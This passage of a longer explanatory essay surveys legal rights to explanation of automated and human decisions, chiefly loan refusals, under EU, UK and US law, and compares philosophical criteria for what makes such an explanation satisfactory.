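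The right in Article 86 has formally existed since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for the article. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes in detail. For systems on the list of sensitive uses, the rules on classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and users now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

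Hardly anyone may be able to use Article 86 yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed date of December 2027 only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, this exempts every system that banks use in December 2026 for now, and permanently if its design stays the same. The preamble adds that sellers can keep supplying copies of an older system without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. No court has yet had to reconcile these provisions, so a judge might read Article 86 more generously.

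The postponed rules also include the duty to tell people that an organisation used a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Until that duty applies, a refused borrower might have to guess that a model was involved before they can ask for an explanation of its role.

BEUC wants official guidelines to make the right more useful. It says organisations should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and should give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain. It also argues that explanations should help people work out whether someone has broken the law, for example by failing to provide effective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. That would require much more than a list of factors, because an applicant who is told only "high debts" can't tell whether anyone at the bank checked the model.

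The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also requires member states to let consumers ask for a clear explanation when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. A decision made partly by a loan officer and partly by a model can qualify, because the processing does not have to be the sole basis of the decision.

### Changes in Britain and Minnesota

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 and lets organisations make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

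The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". British law therefore still treats people and machines differently. These particular safeguards don't apply if an officer takes a real part in the decision, and the officer doesn't have to explain more in their place. UK courts may consider the CJEU's rulings in SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet but don't have to follow them.

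Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, gives consumers stronger rights than most American privacy laws. It applies when a company uses profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, to support a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The consumer can question the result and learn the reason for it. If feasible, the company must also explain what the consumer could have done to get a different decision and what they could do to get one in future. Consumers can also review the data used and, if the decision rested on inaccurate data, have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

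The law serves several of the purposes of explanation unusually well, because it requires the reason to come with advice and a way to fix an error. But it exempts much of the data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates, so it does little for many loan applicants. It also gives no such rights against a purely human decision.

### Whether notices help the people who receive them

Some evidence supports letting people inspect their files. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 consumers examined their credit reports with help from researchers. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and a fifth disputed a report and had an agency change it. For about one in twenty, the correction raised their score enough that they might pay less for a loan. Most refused applicants don't have this help, so they would probably find fewer errors.

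The case for short lists of reasons has less evidence behind it. Selbst and Barocas argue that explanations which satisfy the law may be of limited practical use, but they did not track what applicants did after receiving them. Binns and colleagues measured how fair decisions seemed to people who read different explanations, but did not measure whether the explanations helped them.

Rights that people must enforce themselves can be hard to use, as the Austrian customer's case shows. She had already won a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet owed her information, but she needed further proceedings to establish what that information had to include. Few people would pursue a case that far over €10 a month. A lender or regulator could test notices by sending different versions to refused applicants at random, then counting how many applicants corrected an error, got the refusal overturned or later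 got a loan.

As of December 2026, the main duties are these:

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | Purely human decisions covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal sentencing law | Judge | Defendant and public | Reasons for the sentence | Yes |
| Criminal jury trial, England and US | Nobody on the jury | – | Verdict only | Exempt from giving reasons |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Yes |
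| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | User of a credit report | Person refused | Source of the report, and any score used with its key factors | Yes |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisation that makes the automated decision, including some scoring agencies | Person affected, on request | Data used, and the procedure and principles actually applied | No |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, through national law | Lender | Consumer, on request | Clear explanation of the credit assessment | No |
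| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using a listed high-risk system | Person adversely affected, on request | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No, but mixed decisions are |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisation that makes the automated decision | Person affected | Information about the decision | No |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | Company that uses profiling | Consumer, on request | Reason and, if feasible, what would change the result | No |

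## What makes an explanation satisfactory

An American lender that gives "type of web browser" as its reason for refusing a loan may have complied with the law, but the applicant will probably still want to know why browsers matter. Laws on explanation mostly specify who must explain a decision and how specific the explanation must be. Whether the explanation is good enough depends on its purpose, and even philosophers who defend a right to explanation disagree about what that is.

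### Cause, reason and justification

An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan may want any of three things:

- A cause is something that made a difference to the output. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you" names a cause.
- A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, such as that people who have missed one payment are more likely to miss others.
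- A justification of the rule shows that the bank ought to decide such cases in this way. It might include evidence that the rule predicts defaults and that the bank found no fairer rule that worked as well.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, similarly distinguishes causal from normative explanations, and adds intentional explanations, which give the reasons a person acted on. If Aruna fails to collect her friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is the cause, but it need not be a reason she acted on.

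An explanation can name a true cause without showing whether the decision was fair or helping the person who receives it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that a short loan history made the difference. The lender might use loan history because it indicates how responsibly people handle credit, or only because people with long histories tend to be richer, which is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. The applicant would receive the same true explanation in both cases. A cause can also be too obvious to help anyone, as in Vaassen's example, "your submitting an application caused you to get a rejection letter".

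A decision can also be justified without an explanation of how it was made. Suppose a loan officer refuses someone because of their accent, and the bank later shows that the applicant's income was too low under its published rules. The bank was entitled to refuse the loan, but its account omits the accent. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, calls such an account a "mere justification" and distinguishes it from a justifying explanation, which would also include how and why the officer made the decision.

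### Why feeling satisfied is a poor test

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason without paying attention to its content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenters gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

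| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| **Large favour** | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. The groups were small, so the difference between 60% and 93% is the difference between nine and 14 people agreeing out of 15. The apparent advantage of a real reason for large favours fell just short of statistical significance. When Folkes (1985) partly repeated the experiment in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, people's willingness to help varied with the kind of reason they heard, so they do not simply comply with anything that follows "because".

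A refused loan is more like the large favour, because the applicant has a lot to lose and will probably read the letter closely. The result for small favours is more worrying in the case of an employee who approves dozens of scores a day and only glances at the explanation beside each one. Both comparisons are loose, though, because the experiment measured whether people let someone use a photocopier, not whether they felt they had understood anything.

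More direct evidence shows that a satisfying explanation need not be a good one. Vaassen cites research showing that people trust a decision more when it comes with a plausible explanation, and that they enjoy grasping an explanation for its own sake. Plausible explanations can be false, as the choice blindness experiments showed. Lazar's example is followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, who no doubt think they understand American politics. Conversely, a loan applicant who needed the money may be unhappy with a refusal however well the bank explains it.

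Lazar asks whether an explanation gives its audience a justified understanding, and the answer depends on what they want to do with it. Someone who wants to build the same Lego castle as a friend needs to know how the friend built it, not why. The main criteria for explaining decisions differ in what an explanation should enable the recipient to do.

### Whether people can predict the model

Zerilli proposes that an explanation is often good enough if it is brief, describes the model in terms that resemble beliefs and aims, and lets people predict what the model will do. These predictions should be at least as accurate as those people can make from human decision-makers' explanations. For example, a parole model might rate prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Someone told this can predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scored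 7 will not be rated high-risk on those grounds.

Prediction matters because it tests whether the stated factors actually produced the decision. If they did, the same factors should produce the same output when someone reruns the decision. Zerilli adds that prediction is not enough. A perfect simulation of a model would predict everything the model did without helping anyone understand why, so the explanation also has to be brief.

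The criterion has the advantage of being testable. Researchers could show people some of a loan officer's letters and some explanations of a model's decisions, then ask them to predict how the officer and the model would decide new cases. If people were right 65% of the time about the officer and 70% about the model, the model's explanations would pass. But nobody knows the real figure for human decision-makers, and Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to determine how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motivations. If loan officers' letters turned out to be nearly useless for prediction, a model's explanations could be just as poor and still pass.

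False explanations can also predict well. Suppose a model refuses people from certain postcodes, where nearly everyone has a short credit history. The explanation "We refuse people with short credit histories" would correctly predict most of its refusals. To expose the mistake, researchers would have to change the postcode in a file, leave the credit history alone and see whether the output changed. Zerilli wants predictions to hold for cases that are new to the model, which could include altered files. The criterion is much stronger if predictions must hold for altered files too.

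Even a satisfactory explanation would only purport to justify the decision, as Zerilli acknowledges. People still need to know what good lending or fair sentencing looks like before they can judge whether the decision was justified. Sometimes the explanation gives them enough to condemn it. If it showed that a parole model gave someone a high score because of their Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, that person would have grounds for a legal challenge.

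### Whether people can speak up for themselves

Vredenburgh starts with affected people's need for informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. People have a strong claim to this ability when they cannot reasonably avoid an institution that has power over them. The claim applies to bureaucracies as much as to models.

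One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family to tell them what a "red" score might mean legally. Vredenburgh argues that applicants need to know why an employer thinks the test is relevant, because otherwise they cannot tell whether there is anything to contest.

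On this view, an explanation should outline the relevant rules, give the main reasons for having them, and provide general information about what causes the outcomes the rules reward. A lender would explain which factors it considers and why, and what generally helps people repay their loans. It would not have to reconstruct how the model processed one applicant's file. Since even a clear account of the rules can be hard to use, applicants should also have free access to experts, much as welfare claimants may have a caseworker.

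Knowing a general rule can be enough to correct individual mistakes. Australia's automated debt-collection system, known as Robodebt, estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from seasonal work in half the year and nothing in the other half, when they claimed benefits. The system would assume they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and might demand the benefits back. Vredenburgh points out that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest such demands without a detailed explanation of their own notice.

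This works when the rule is simple. For complex models, Vredenburgh suggests that a bank could keep the model and explain its decisions with a simpler approximation, and calls such explanations "possible and cheap". They are cheap to produce, but the bank would also have to check that they were accurate enough, and the experiments on feature attributions suggest that many are not. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations can be useless or harmful. The right would also rule out opaque systems that distribute high-stakes harms or entitlements if people cannot learn how to comply with the rules.

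In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. They argue that explanations help people advocate for themselves only if they are true and people can check them. Some decisions depend on criteria that nobody can fully state in advance, and demanding true, checkable explanations would make those decisions worse, whether people or AI systems made them. A panel choosing a novelist for a prize cannot write down most of what it is looking for, though a bank approving standard loans probably can. Where people are still owed a detailed explanation, Cordasco and Véliz base that obligation on legality, fairness and trust.

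### Whether people can plan their lives

Vaassen bases the demand for transparency on autonomy, the ability to shape one's life through deliberate action. People study, save and drive carefully partly because they expect these things to influence later decisions about them. If they cannot find out what influences a decision, they cannot prepare for it. This would be a problem even if a model were always accurate and fair, and it would be equally serious if a person made the decision, so the demand does not involve a double standard.

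An explanation has to tell people which causes they could act on and how the decision would change if they did. It is often most useful before the decision. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage in three years would rather know now that the lender considers missed payments than find out when they are refused. Taylor adds that causes people can't change are worth knowing too. A person whose health insurer refuses a claim because of an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system.

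This criterion is easier to meet than Vredenburgh's because it does not require the bank to defend its rule. "You would have got the loan if you had used Firefox" gives the applicant something to change, and might be all they need to get the loan next time. But it gives them no reason to think the bank should have this power over them. The criterion also requires true causes, so it would exclude an officer's sincere but mistaken account, which would lead the applicant to change something that had not mattered.

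### Whether the public can check who has power over it

Lazar is less concerned with the refused applicant than with the public. Organisations use computer systems to govern people, and power over people is objectionable unless those who hold it have the right to use it and follow proper procedures. The public must be able to find out whether they do. In one of Lazar's examples, a town authorises 100 special constables to enforce its litter laws but selects them in secret and keeps no record. When one orders you to pick up litter, you cannot tell whether they have any authority, and Lazar argues that in effect they have none.

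A reasonably competent citizen should therefore be able to learn:

- which rules the system applied, and on what evidence
- whether it treated similar people alike
- whether a small change in the data, or an arbitrary choice between equally good models, would have reversed the result
- whether it relied on causes where causes matter, or only on correlations
- who is responsible for the system, and who authorised them to use it

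None of this requires a detailed account of how the model calculates its outputs. Institutions can also answer these questions about human decisions without looking into anyone's mind, as Lazar replies to Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people are opaque too. Institutions must be able to provide such explanations when asked, but do not have to explain every decision as they make it. Most of the information concerns the whole system, and Buijsman warns that this may give people grounds to protest against a system but does little to help someone challenge a single decision.

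London's argument that doctors rightly use effective treatments nobody can explain does not carry over easily to other decisions. Lazar points out that a good health system can test treatments in trials, and that patients have reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. A bank, by contrast, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and its interests differ from theirs.

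This criterion is harder to apply to a single private lender, because a bank that refuses a loan is not obviously governing the applicant, who can try elsewhere. The case is stronger for a credit agency whose scores most lenders use, because it can set terms for the whole market though no one voted for it.

### Doubts about a right to explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a decision, because it would be superfluous, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to get what they want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in social policy.

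Useful explanations seem fairly common in lending, since many consumers in the US study of credit reports found errors. A right to see the file would often be enough, as Karlan and Kugelberg could argue, because those consumers found the errors by reading their files. But a file can contain hundreds of entries, and someone who knows that a missed payment in March decided the outcome knows which one to check.

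Taylor accepts that people have good motives for wanting explanations but doubts that opaque systems can satisfy them. It may be impossible to establish reliably what made the difference to an output. Some people also want the reasons behind a decision, but asking a machine for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained on you. A right to explanation would also expose companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

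These objections are weaker for loans than for some other decisions. A bank can find out what affected a decision by changing the applicant's file and rerunning the model. It can also give its own reasons for using loan history, and Taylor acknowledges that a model might have reasons "by proxy" in this way, although companies often hide them. A law can require companies to disclose them. American lenders already have to give specific reasons for refusals, so part of the scrutiny is not new. An audit of outcomes would be better than an explanation at showing that a bank favours the rich, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. Taylor leaves open how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

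*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025, *Journal of Human-Technology Relations*) makes the most sweeping case against post hoc methods, arguing that there is no ethical need for the explanations they can provide. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check with a biopsy, so knowing the reason for the classification adds nothing. A judgment such as "this is the best candidate" has no comparable test, so an explanation would be valuable. But Robbins thinks post hoc methods cannot supply a trustworthy one, because they put one opaque process on top of another. This is like asking an outside committee to guess how a hiring committee made its choice without speaking to its members.

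The mole example fails when the model classifies a mole as harmless, because the doctor may then not order a biopsy, and this is the case in which a mistake could kill the patient. Robbins also argues, like Günther and Kasirzadeh, that nobody can check an explanation without already understanding the model, but the randomisation tests exposed unfaithful saliency maps without anyone interpreting the network.

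Robbins's argument about discrimination is stronger. A list of factors that omits race does not show that the model ignores race, because an address or a combination of other facts may stand in for it. This is a good reason not to use such lists to clear a model of discrimination, but they can still be useful to an applicant who only wants to know whether the bank had the right file.

### One refusal explained in four ways

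Consider again the applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment, whose score of 0.41 fell short of the cutoff of 0.50. The bank could explain the refusal in three ways:

- It could publish the full weights, meaning every fitted number in the model and the program that combines them.
- It could list weighted factors. The average applicant scores 0.62. The missed payment took off 0.14, the income took off 0.10, and a long stay at one address added 0.03, which leaves 0.41.
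- It could give a counterfactual: "Without the missed payment in March, we would have approved the loan."

Now suppose a loan officer refuses the same application without using the model and writes: "Your income is low for these repayments, and you missed a payment in March. People who have recently missed a payment often fall behind again."

The table shows how far each explanation meets the four criteria.

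| | Predicting decisions (Zerilli) | Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | Autonomy (Vaassen) | Legitimate authority (Lazar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full weights** | Not for a person, though a computer could predict every output | No, they give no reasons and few people could use them | No, unless the applicant has software to test changes | Partly, since experts could test for equal treatment and stability |
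| **Weighted factors** | Only if the factors roughly add up in the model | Partly, they name factors but give no reasons | Partly, they don't say what change would be enough | Partly, they may reveal an improper factor |
| **Counterfactual** | Only for the change it mentions | Partly, it can expose an error but gives no reasons | Yes, if the applicant can make the change and the model stays the same | Very little, unless many of them compare similar people |
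| **Officer's reasons** | Unknown, because nobody has measured the human standard | Largely, if they reflect the bank's actual rules | Only if these reasons really decided the matter | Partly, they identify a responsible person but not how others fared |

No row meets all four criteria. The full weights give the most complete account of what caused the output but are the least useful to the applicant. Only the officer's letter contains a reason, but it is also the only explanation whose truth the bank can't test by running the decision again. The list of factors adds up correctly, but the example with two flags showed that clearing the missed payment would not necessarily add 0.14 to the applicant's score. The counterfactual settles what clearing the missed payment would do, but it doesn't explain why one missed payment should be a reason to refuse anyone a loan.

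The ranking also depends on what has gone wrong. If the payment belonged to someone else with the same name, the applicant could spot the error from any of the explanations except the full weights. If the bank refuses members of a minority more often than other people with the same finances, a single applicant could not tell from any of the four. Experts might discover it from the full weights, and a regulator could discover it by comparing many decisions.

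Combining the explanations would help. The bank could write that it refused the loan because of the missed payment in March, that it would otherwise have approved it, and that it counts missed payments because they predict defaults among its customers. It could also name the company that reported the payment, and give a regulator the weights and its test results. This would largely meet all four criteria, but only if the bank had checked the counterfactual on the model and had evidence for its claim about defaults. If the model relied on hundreds of interacting factors, the bank might be unable to write such a short letter truthfully.

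### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some disagreements about explanation would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose tests proved that a bank's model never wrongly refused anyone and treated all groups alike, but no applicant could find out how it worked. Someone who cares only about outcomes would have no complaint. Vaassen would still object that people could not plan for its decisions. Lazar, who says people have good reason to want even a wise and kind dictator gone, would also object if the model had power over enough people. This disagreement is about whether understanding and control matter apart from their results, so more evidence would not settle it. Nor would evidence settle whether a bank owes its explanation mainly to the applicant or to the public.

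Other disputes are largely about facts. Robbins and the defenders of post hoc methods disagree about whether anyone can check an explanation, and researchers can investigate that for each method. Taylor calls it an open empirical question whether people can find out what made the difference in complex systems. Karlan and Kugelberg say that explanations are rarely the only way to catch a bad decision. To test this, a regulator could examine a few thousand overturned refusals and count how many errors came to light through an explanation, how many through a copy of the file and how many through an audit. Whether explanations exposed enough errors to support a right to explanation would still be a question of values.

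Whether an explainable model is worth a loss of accuracy depends on both facts and values. A bank could measure the loss by building the best model it can explain truthfully and comparing it with its opaque one. If the explainable model made eight more mistakes in every thousand decisions, people who accepted that figure could still disagree about whether eight was too many.
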